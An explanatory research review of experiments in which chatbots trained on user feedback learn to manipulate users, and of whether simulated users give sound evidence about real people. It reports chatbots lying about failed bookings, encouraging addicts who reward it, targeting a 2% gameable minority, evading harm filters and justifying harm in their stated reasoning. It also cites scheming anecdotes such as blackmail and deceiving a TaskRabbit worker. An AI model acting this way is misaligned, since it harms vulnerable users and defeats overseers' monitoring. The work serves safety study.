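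When every simulated user gave gameable feedback, these behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues had not taken this for granted, because the starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations, and KTO explores only by random sampling, so nothing directed it towards harmful replies. They think KTO picked up on subtle differences between mostly harmless replies and followed them. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, even though Williams and colleagues had tuned the training less carefully for them. An earlier training method, which imitated the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

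This process differs from the one Russell describes. Therapy-talk and political-questions conversations end after a single reply, so the chatbot cannot gain from changing the user's later tastes. It gets its rating by approving of what the user already wants. In the other two settings, the chatbot does steer the user, by giving them a false belief about a booking or changing what they do. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and avoid the word "tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. A single reply can do harm, so the forecast for chatbots does not depend on long campaigns of persuasion.

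### Targeting two users in a hundred

Few real people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, and many would prefer difficult but honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, with users who rated honest advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy-talk chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while treating almost everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

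Let p be the share of gameable users, and suppose that a harmful reply gains a rating points from a gameable user and loses b points from anyone else. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gains points overall from harmful replies only if pa > (1 − p)b. If a and b are equal, this means more than half of all users must be gameable. But a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give harmful replies only to gameable users, so it gains points overall for any p above zero.

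Most cues are less reliable than that. If some cue is L times as common among gameable users as among others, a harmful reply to a user who shows it pays only when

L × p/(1 − p) > b/a.

With a and b equal and half of the users gameable, any L above 1 is enough. With 2% gameable, L must exceed 49.

The cue in the main experiment was very strong, because each user came with a written profile and only the gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than in the main experiment. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more cautious. When they removed the profiles and made the users' messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot had trouble distinguishing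 the two kinds of user after one message but not after two.

In the most demanding version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said next. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. But half of the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable. If a chatbot made the same errors among 1,000 users, of whom 20 were gameable, it would give harmful replies to 15 of the 20 and to 196 of the other 980. About thirteen users would dislike such a reply for each one who rewarded it, so training would probably discourage the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of gameable users. The 2% result therefore depends on a strong cue, and the results with weak cues depend on a large share of gameable users.

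Real products may well supply strong cues. The profile partly stands in for what a chatbot could gather over very long conversations, and some chatbots already store facts about each user. Training may also depend on the number of gameable users rather than their share, just as a language model can learn about a small town mentioned in only a tiny part of its training text. If 2% of the users on a service with 100 million users were gameable, that would be two million people.

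### Safety training, filters and benchmarks

A forecast about real products also has to account for safeguards. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that trained the chatbot against the conversations the filter had rejected. Filtering often helped, but no version clearly did best. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) gives the example of a user who wants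 tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replies that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. Carroll compares the process to a game of whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place, and a behaviour that is harder to detect can emerge.

Filtering failed in two ways. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter missed many of the subtler nudges, although its booking instructions explained that users could not see errors and that hiding one was deceptive. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. It may have extrapolated from them, because if slightly worse replies regularly earn slightly better ratings, training can make the chatbot behave worse than any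 example in its data. In that case, removing every harmful conversation would not be enough, and a developer would also have to check whether worse replies get higher ratings in the acceptable ones.

Standard tests revealed little of the chatbots' harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks, which check whether a model changes its answers or feedback to suit the user's stated opinion, and a toxicity benchmark, which checks for offensive text. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data to the training improved the therapy-talk chatbot's benchmark scores but did little to stop its harmful behaviour.

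The benchmarks did not include the profile that triggered the behaviour, so this was a hard test for them. Adding a gullible user's profile to every benchmark question would take little effort and would probably expose much of the problem. But the favourite-colour experiment shows that the trigger can be something no evaluator would think to include. A company can avoid guessing at triggers by checking its chatbot's replies to the users the chatbot was trained on, though outside evaluators rarely have access to those conversations.

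Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a dependable check either. When Williams and colleagues told a therapy-talk chatbot to write out its motives before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked only for openly stated bad intentions would have found few. In one extreme test, according to the user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine, yet only one of twenty replies advised him not to. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

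### From simulated ratings to real ones

Williams and colleagues say they aim to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to establish how often it happens. The harmful behaviour emerged reliably in their simulations, but they claim only that it could emerge in real products. They support this claim by arguing that feedback from real users is flawed in similar ways, that a small minority of users with gameable feedback is enough for the behaviour to emerge, and that better training methods will exploit these flaws more effectively.

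People who hold this view have good reasons to expect flawed feedback from real users. Users like agreement, often rate a reply before they know its consequences, and see only part of what a chatbot does. The last problem isn't limited to a gullible minority, since anyone who is told that a flight is booked will be satisfied until they find out that it isn't. Booking-assistance is therefore the easiest of the four settings to imagine in a real product.

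The simulation's details still favour deception. The tool fails every time, and the instructions for the model that rates the replies state that the user dislikes errors. The chatbot's instructions state that users will not know about an error unless it mentions one, but also forbid it to invent ticket details. A real company could largely remove this incentive to deceive by comparing the chatbot's statements with the tool's records, or by asking users for a rating after the trip. The forecast is more convincing for tasks whose outcomes are harder to check.

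For therapy-talk, the argument depends on a gameable minority whose size the researchers chose. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the rating model that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend and that all other users would like it to tell them not to. When a listener at the talk asked how to tell whether a user is gameable, Carroll answered that the researchers set this up themselves. The experiment shows what training does if 2% of users give such feedback, but it provides no evidence that 2% of real users do.

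Williams and colleagues acknowledge this condition, arguing that their results matter to anyone who accepts that a few real users would reward harmful replies. Some people plausibly enjoy being told to do what they already want to do, but to reward a reply they must also rate it. The simulation omits this step by scoring every conversation and labeling those with the highest and lowest scores, partly because the rating models were very bad at rating only occasionally, as people do. If 2% of users were gameable and pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button five times as often as other users, they would supply about 9% of the ratings. If they pressed it a tenth as often, they would supply about 0.2%.

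The action-advice setting has a bigger problem, because a simulated user who takes the risky action always has a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and suggest that a chatbot could instead learn to identify the users most likely to enjoy the action in the short term and encourage only them. This is possible, but their experiment with mixed users covered only therapy-talk, so the suggestion depends on the targeting result carrying over to action-advice.

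The claim about better training methods is plausible. KTO explores poorly, so a method that tried more varied replies should find more ways to raise ratings. Longer conversations should also give a chatbot more opportunity to build trust or change someone's mind. But when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and they concluded that their method was not good enough, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. The experiment therefore does not support the most alarming version of the forecast, in which a chatbot gradually changes a person over many conversations. Filters may also improve along with training methods, and the experiment cannot show which will improve faster.

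Williams and colleagues did not test real users, but they point to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that found related effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. They consider it a conservative guide to the effects on real users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its reply and so cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. This is a good argument about targeting, but users differ from evaluators in other ways. They know what they wanted from the conversation and may later discover that the answer was wrong, whereas an evaluator usually moves on to the next task.

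They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, they found the chatbot's messages looked consistent with their own models' output. This makes the forecast somewhat more credible, but it cannot show that feedback training caused the chatbots' behavior. Companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, and a chatbot can encourage harm for other reasons, including weak safety training.

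The evidence is therefore stronger for some kinds of manipulation than for others. A system can learn to hide a failure from ordinary users if they rate it before they can discover the failure, so real training on such ratings could plausibly produce this behavior. A system learns to encourage an addict only if some users reward this and reveal themselves clearly enough for the system to recognize them, and both conditions are assumptions of the simulation.

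### When simulated users do the real training

The simulated users discussed so far stand in for the people who would rate a real product. Developers now also use simulated users to train assistants directly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict how a text-based environment will respond to an AI agent. It counts simulated users among these models, alongside simulated websites and software, and describes how developers train agents inside them.

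Another argument does not depend on simulated users resembling people. If a company trains its assistant with simulated users and the assistant learns to raise its reward by exploiting their quirks, it has learned this in a real training run, even if no human shares those quirks. A critic can still doubt that the assistant will do the same to people, but cannot dismiss the behaviour as something that happens only in a researcher's model.

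*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* shows how such a run can go wrong. Copies of one small assistant were trained on different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another had additional training on real people's messages to chatbots. Separate judge models scored each conversation out of 100. Training on the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5. The same assistant's score with the simulator trained on human messages rose only from 60.9 to 72.9, so much of what it had learned worked best on the simulator it trained with.

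Human participants noticed even less improvement. In one study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. They chose the assistant trained on the role-playing model over the untrained one 51% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They chose the assistant trained on the more human-like simulator over the untrained one 58% of the time.

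The participants' comments suggest that the assistant kept the habits it had learned from the simulator when it talked to real people. They often described the replies of the assistant trained on the role-playing model as stiff and full of bullet points, and those of the untrained assistant as concise and direct. But people did not reward the trained assistant's habits as the judges had. This matters for manipulation because an assistant that has learned to conceal errors from simulated users might also conceal them from real ones, whether or not real users rate it higher as a result.

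The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained also behaved harmfully in sub-environments they had not trained on, and sometimes in entirely different settings. For instance, a chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings. The users in all these settings were simulated, so the results make transfer to real people more plausible but don't demonstrate it.

More realistic simulators could make agents' good and bad habits transfer better. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. They wanted it to reproduce awkward behaviour, such as withholding information or changing requirements halfway through, because off-the-shelf models are more cooperative than people. They then froze the simulator and trained agents on it.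 Across eight environments, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held with all nine other simulated users in the evaluation.

In one version of the method, the simulator writes the user's private thoughts before each message. A "coach" model turns those thoughts and the user's next message into notes on how the agent could have anticipated the user's needs. The agent learns from these notes during training but does not see them once it is in use. This should make an agent better at helping people who do not say exactly what they want. The same skill would also help an agent that gained from misleading people, although Phan and colleagues did not test for this.

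Whether such an agent gains from misleading anyone depends on its reward. Williams and colleagues rewarded their agent only for the simulated user's approval. Phan and colleagues rewarded their agents for performance on the task, and the judges in the writing-assistant experiment could see the simulated user's goal. Both arrangements give an assistant less reason to flatter, though neither removes every way of scoring well without helping. The argument from real training runs is therefore strongest for companies that reward an assistant directly for a simulated user's satisfaction. Even there, it establishes only what the assistant has learned to do to the simulator. Finding out whether the assistant does the same to people requires testing it on people, and neither the writing study nor the work at Meta measured manipulation.

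## The objection that the result is built into the simulator

Sceptics can accept that the training runs went as reported and still deny that they are evidence about real people. The simulator's designer decided how the simulated users would react. If the designer writes users whom a system can steer to get more reward, a competent learning algorithm trained on them will learn to steer them. On this view, the result follows from what the designer assumed about users.

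Bayes' rule makes the charge precise. Let S be the hypothesis that systems can profitably steer real people, and E the result that a policy learned to steer simulated ones. Then

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)].

The left side is the odds on S after seeing the result, and the last term is the odds before. The designer fixed the users' reactions before training began, so the policy would have learned to steer those users whether or not real people react the same way. E is therefore equally likely in both cases, so the middle ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If the designer took the reactions from data about people, that data may well change the odds, but a reader could have learned as much from the data alone.

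The objection applies to both main experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose how far each article would polarise a reader, and Williams and colleagues told the rating model which users would like harmful encouragement. Neither choice implies bad faith, since nobody can study steering with simulated users who never change or reward it.

### One line of code

Designers also choose how to measure the outcome, and Winecoff and colleagues show that this choice can matter as much as how the simulated users behave. They compare four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which a recommender shows people an ever narrower range of things they already like. The results of two simulations pointed to the recommender as the cause, while the results of the other two pointed to the users' own habits and suggested that recommendations only change the speed of the narrowing or even prevent it.

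Two differences between the studies could explain their disagreement. Only the second pair of simulations gave users biases, such as liking an item more after each encounter. The studies also measured narrowing differently, with some comparing one person's choices over time and others comparing different people's choices. One of the studies that found the recommender didn't narrow each person's choices also compared people with each other, and found that recommendations made them more alike. A recommender might therefore broaden what each person reads while making different people's reading more similar.

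Winecoff and colleagues then tried to replicate a simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, which took months even though the original report was detailed. The simulation pairs each user with the most similar other user, counts the items the two have in common, and compares that count with the count under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. Chaney and colleagues had chosen the pairs using the algorithm's current estimate of users' tastes, but Winecoff and colleagues first assumed that they had used the true tastes. Both methods are reasonable, and they differ by one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did when the pairs came from estimated tastes, but two standard recommenders made users less alike when the pairs came from true tastes.

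A steering experiment involves similar choices, such as whether to measure drift from a user's starting tastes or from the tastes the user would have developed anyway. Winecoff and colleagues conclude that simulation studies of recommenders, whose designs vary and whose code is often unpublished, have produced little general knowledge. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict how a platform affects its users. It matters less for an existence proof, which has to hold only in its own set-up, though other people need the code to check it.

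### Chimpanzees and contrived scenarios

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make related criticisms of research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

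Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Other studies lack a useful control. In one, researchers instructed a model to underperform on dangerous questions and it did, but they had not ruled out that it was simply following instructions. In another, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to block other ways of reaching the model's goal.

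The complaint about overclaiming applies even to careful researchers, because other people can ignore their caveats and cite the work as stronger evidence than it is. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who demonstrated deception about insider trading but called their single example only "an existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely such deception is.

These criticisms only partly apply to experiments that train on simulated users. Williams and colleagues reported rates as well as transcripts, compared gameable users with others, and never prompted the chatbot to encourage harm. But they did prompt the rating model to reward such encouragement, so the kind of prompting that Summerfield and colleagues object to still affects the chatbot through the simulated user's ratings.

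Summerfield and colleagues suggest retelling an alarming experiment with a harmless cover story to see how alarming it still seems. Suppose some simulated users gave high ratings to replies in rhyme, and the chatbot learned to rhyme only for them. Few people would find this surprising or sinister. The original experiment differs mainly in that the chatbot's developers had trained it not to do what it learned to do.

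### What the circularity charge leaves standing

A good reply to this objection is that the result can change the odds on a hypothesis about training, even though the Bayesian argument shows that it cannot change the odds on a hypothesis about people. If standard safety training reliably stopped a chatbot from learning to harm users who reward harm, the chatbot should have kept behaving well even with simulated users written to be gameable. It didn't, so the experiment is evidence against that hypothesis.

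The strategies that emerge can also be informative, even when the weakness they exploit is not. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, but the recommender learned on its own to include a phase in which it works out a user's politics. The more a policy has to learn, the weaker the objection that the designer built in the result.

Another reply is that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every user. If a company promises that its training method will never produce a system that steers users, a single simulated user who is steered refutes the promise, as long as a real person could resemble that user. This reply requires far less evidence than a forecast does, because it is much easier to show that a few people are susceptible than that most people are.

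A training run at the Chinese technology company Baidu answers the objection more directly, because nobody had written a weakness into the simulated user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward depended on whether the company's database ended up in the correct state, so pleasing the customer earned nothing in itself. They trained one agent with the simulator's temperature at 0.1, which made the customer's replies very predictable, and another with it at 1.0, which made them more varied.

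The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high when DeepSeek played the customer. The second agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first's. They call this "user simulator hacking" and think the first agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or more favourable replies from DeepSeek, though they infer this from the scores.

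This case weakens the objection that designers wrote the result into the simulator, because a policy can find a weakness that no designer chose. Designers' choices therefore cannot fully explain the result. But the case supports the objection that the result reflects the simulator rather than real people, since the weakness was probably specific to DeepSeek and not shared by customers. Anyone who measured the agent's influence only on its training partner would have overestimated its influence on others and raised a false alarm because of a simulator artifact.

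Whether a simulation provides evidence about people therefore depends on how closely its users resemble people in the respects that made steering pay.

### Which differences matter

A simulated user can be unrealistic in ways that do not affect what a policy learns. For example, adding two points to every rating does not change the gap between the reward for steering a user and the reward for treating them honestly, so the best policy stays the same. A simulator is more likely to cause a false alarm if it makes this gap too large, and false reassurance if it makes the gap too small.

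In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) report that simulators can show behaviour that people rarely show, or miss behaviour that people do show. If the behaviour is a weakness that an AI system could exploit, the first error tends to make the system look more dangerous to real people than it is, and the second tends to make it look safer.

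Mehri and colleagues gave 24 simulators the goals of real ChatGPT users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared the share of real users in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated users, Q. Their overall measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

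where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over clusters of P × log(P/M). It is zero if the two distributions match. On coding tasks, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028, and the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. The gap was larger for writing.

Mehri and colleagues also scored missed behaviour and invented behaviour separately, and for most simulators the two scores were about the same. For GPT-5.4 on coding, they were 0.261 for missed behaviour and 0.265 for invented behaviour. These scores cover how people make requests and respond to answers, not how susceptible they are to manipulation, but they give no reason to presume that simulators err mostly in one direction.

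### People and their simulated twins

The most detailed comparison is *PRISM-X*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, which also tests how training on real people's feedback changes a chatbot. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot replies for an earlier project, PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, tried four chatbots without knowing which was which.

Each participant compared four chatbots. The first was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had fine-tuned the second on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a learned adjustment for each person. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the person in its prompt. Each participant had four rounds of conversation, on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they talked to all four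 chatbots side by side, then ranked and rated them.

On a 100-point scale, people rated the personalised fine-tuned chatbot 5.8 points above ordinary Llama and the pooled fine-tuned one 4.3 points above it. The chatbot with the written description did worse than ordinary Llama. Adjusting to the individual therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from training on pooled ratings.

A separate model then scored the replies for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63. Relationship-seeking here means acting like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Fine-tuning had also made the replies longer and more specific. With length held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.11 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking, and 4.88 points higher for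 each point of specificity.

The circularity objection does not apply to this part of the study, because the ratings came from people who were not told to reward flattery. Training a chatbot on those ratings made it more flattering, and people rated the flattering replies higher. The effect was modest, though. Multiplying the increase in each trait by its association with ratings suggests that sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points of the fine-tuned chatbots' advantage, and specificity for about 2.2. These are correlations from short conversations, and a half-point rise in sycophancy is much milder than encouraging an addiction.

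Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated twins. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI behaviour, and asked it to play that person. Some twins ranked the transcripts of their human counterpart's conversations, while others held and ranked their own.

The twins got the overall picture right. The estimated popularity of the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the human results, although four chatbots make for a coarse test, and the twins who read the human transcripts swapped the top two. They were much worse at predicting individuals. The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which for four chatbots is

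τ = (C − D) / 6,

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Random rankings average zero. People's ratings agreed with their own rankings at 0.57, which is roughly 79% of pairs in the same order. Twins who read the human transcripts reached 0.22, or 61% of pairs, and twins who held their own conversations reached 0.11, or about 56%.

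Poor predictions of individuals do not by themselves favour either error, but they matter for any claim about targeting. A chatbot that manipulates only the two users in a hundred who would reward it depends on differences between people that these twins failed to reproduce.

The twins differed from people in other ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction:

| What differed | People | Twins holding their own conversations | Error it favours |
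|---|---|---|---|
| User's own sycophancy (1–10) | 1.18 | 3.41 | False alarm |
| Chatbot's sycophancy | Lower | 0.41 points higher | False alarm |
| Chatbot's next reply after the user becomes more sycophantic | More sycophantic | Less sycophantic | False reassurance |
| Effect of relationship-seeking on a chatbot's odds of ranking first | Raises them (×1.12) | Roughly none (×0.96) | False reassurance |
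| Effect of sycophancy on those odds | Raises them (×1.18) | Much the same | Neither |
| How often the first chatbot listed ranked first | 24.1% | 44.9% | Neither |
| Conversations about emotional wellbeing | Most varied of the four topics | Nearly all alike | False reassurance |

The first two rows point towards a false alarm, because an evaluator would see more flattery than real conversations contain, and a user who goes along with everything looks easy to lead. The third row covers changes over time. In human conversations, sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other on the next turn. With the twins, the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so, so a researcher looking for escalating mutual flattery would have missed a pattern that occurs with people.

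The twins' preference for whichever chatbot came first is a pure artifact. A policy could exploit this preference only by controlling the order. Otherwise, the preference adds noise to the reward. The uniform conversations about wellbeing are more worrying. People in unusual distress are among those a chatbot could harm most, and a simulation that never produces such people cannot be used to test how the chatbot would treat them.

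The twins used a simple prompt and a model that was already old when the paper appeared, so Kirk and colleagues present them as a test of a common method rather than of the best available one.

### Customers who never lose their temper

Zhou and colleagues measured how these differences affect an agent's success. Their customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to provide every detail at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. About 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

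An agent that argues or flatters plausibly finds it easier to manipulate simulated users, since a cooperative listener puts up less resistance, so the simulated results could be a false alarm. But for an agent that hides its failures, they could be falsely reassuring. The agent fails about 36 times in 100 with people and as few as 22 times in 100 with a simulator, so it has more failures to hide with people, and angry customers give it a stronger reason to hide them.

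The agent succeeded less often with four simulators that developers had specially trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions. A simulator can therefore be harder to deal with than people without being more like them, so making a simulator tougher may not prevent a false alarm. Better prompting may not prevent one either. When the researchers used their findings to rewrite one simulator's prompt, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

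The ratings are less informative about the direction of any bias. GPT-5.1 rated agents more generously than people did on how human they seemed and whether it would use them again, but slightly more strictly on whether the task had succeeded. If it is equally generous to honest and dishonest agents, the error cancels out of G.

A more relevant finding is that the human customers rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the check being too strict, and audits have found errors in the benchmark. But customers cannot see the database, so some who rated a conversation as successful may have been wrong about what the agent had done.

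### Users who correct their own mistakes

How much a chatbot gains from sycophancy depends on how users react when it corrects them and when it agrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users' reactions in 1,777 WildChat conversations where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user said. Simulators received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message.

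Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

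Sycophancy matters most when the user is mistaken. In those conversations, the shares who pushed back were:

| What the chatbot did | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the user's mistake | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Endorsed the user's mistake | 12.2% | 58.1% |

If a training process treated pushback as a bad rating, it would reward sycophancy with real users, because endorsing the mistake would reduce pushback by about 7 percentage points, but it would reward honesty with Luna, because endorsing the mistake would increase pushback by 37 points. Of the known differences between simulated and real users, this one most clearly favours false reassurance.

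The comparison has limits. Nobody assigned the challenges and endorsements at random, so the two rows come from different conversations. Another GPT model judged who was right, and Huang did not plan this part of the analysis in advance. Pushing back also differs from giving a thumbs-down.

Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did better in one respect, changing their behaviour after a challenge about as much as people did. But both pushed back far more often than people overall, and still pushed back more when they judged the chatbot to be wrong. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it react to disagreement as people do. Telling Luna to use only what the user knew reduced the rate at which it objected to endorsed mistakes from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the rate for people.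 A sycophancy test that uses such a simulator therefore tests the chatbot on a user who is unusually hard to flatter with a falsehood.

### How easily simulated minds change

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how arguments change beliefs in language models and in people, using an online forum where people state a view and confirm whether a reply changed it. Language models playing these people gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulation would therefore tend to underestimate the influence of a chatbot that appeals to people's feelings and overestimate the influence of one that makes a show of expertise.

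The results also depend on how a simulator represents beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a plain language model used as the simulator was too easily persuaded by a naive persuader, which makes a false alarm more likely. A simulator that tracked its beliefs explicitly, in a network of probabilities, was persuaded less. Changing the simulator also changed which of several leading models seemed most persuasive, so a ranking of chatbots by persuasiveness may partly reflect the choice of simulator.

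In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views before and after reading Reddit comments, then simulated each person with six models. When given the person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic tendency to move too far in either direction, although their errors about individuals varied. Pohl and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable without real starting views, which most simulations of social media lack.

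Some models refuse to play the simulated user. When Phan and colleagues tested their agents on a persuasion task, Claude Opus 5 refused to act as the person being persuaded, and the software recorded zeros. The researchers point out that these zeros do not measure the agent's ability. A reader who missed this would mistake the simulator's refusal for evidence that the agent is harmless.

### When the simulated person changes identity

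Even a simulator that behaves like a person in every conversation can produce a wrong estimate of a chatbot's effect. Researchers often run the same simulated users with two chatbots and attribute any difference in outcome to the chatbots. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the simulated users may also differ between the two runs.

A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person unspecified, and a language model fills in the rest from the conversation. If a health coach talks in technical terms, the model may start playing a serious athlete. If the coach keeps things general, the model may play someone who rarely exercises. In symbols, let A be the chatbot, L what the prompt says about the user, X everything true of the user, and Y the outcome. The simulation estimates

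E[Y | A, L] = ∫ E[Y | A, X, L] · P(X | A, L) dX.

In a randomised experiment on people, P(X | A, L) is the same for both chatbots, because a person's past doesn't depend on which chatbot they get. In the simulation, it can differ between the chatbots, and the comparison then mixes the effect of the chatbot with a difference between the two groups of users.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things a chatbot could not change, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, a chatbot spoke well or badly of a book, and the simulated user then reported how likely they were to read it. With many models, the answers to the background questions differed between the two versions. The estimated effect of the chatbot also changed as the researchers added detail to the user's description, before levelling off. Details closely related to the topic usually helped most,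 while generic facts such as income and region sometimes made the problem worse.

The bias can inflate or shrink the measured effect. For example, when a chatbot encourages gambling, the model simulating the user may infer from the conversation that its character already gambles. The chatbot will then seem to have persuaded someone who needed no persuading. If the model instead infers that anyone who needs so much encouragement must be cautious, the simulation may miss a real effect. A policy might also learn to say whatever turns the simulated user into someone who gives high ratings. Hand-written click models avoid the problem because only their rules can change a user's traits.

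### Testing a policy on simulators it has not met

Every simulator has its own quirks, so one check is to train a system on one simulator and test it on others. Zeng and colleagues did this by training their agent with DeepSeek as the simulator and testing it with GPT-4.1. To check for steering this way, a researcher would train one policy with an incentive to steer and a similar one without it, freeze both, and compare them on simulators built by different teams using different methods.

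If the first policy still steers the new users more than the second does, its strategy does not depend on the peculiarities of one model or prompt. How strong this is as evidence about people depends on how independent the simulators are. Suppose a sceptic gives even odds that a strategy is an artifact rather than something that would also work on people, and that a strategy that works on people has a 90% chance of working on any given simulator. If an artifact of one simulator has only a 10% chance of working on another, success on three new simulators raises the odds against an artifact to 0.9³/0.1³, or 729 to 1. If the simulators share most of their quirks, so that the chance is 70%, the odds rise to 0.9³/0.7³, or about 2 to 1.

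The second case is probably closer to the truth for role-playing models. When Mehri and colleagues compared their 24 simulators with each other, all but a few behaved alike, so testing on five similar models may add little to testing on one. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that agreement across simulators cannot replace a check on people when the claim is about real users.

If the strategy fails on the new simulator, the reason is also unclear. The strategy may have been an artifact of the first simulator, or the new one may lack a weakness that people have. A chatbot that had learned to endorse users' mistakes would fail with Luna, but real users might well reward it. The policy may also have learned wording that works only on the simulator it trained with, even though the new simulated users have a similar weakness. To check for this, the researcher can train a fresh policy on the second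 simulator. If that policy also learns to steer users, the incentive exists in both simulators, even though the first policy's strategy did not transfer.

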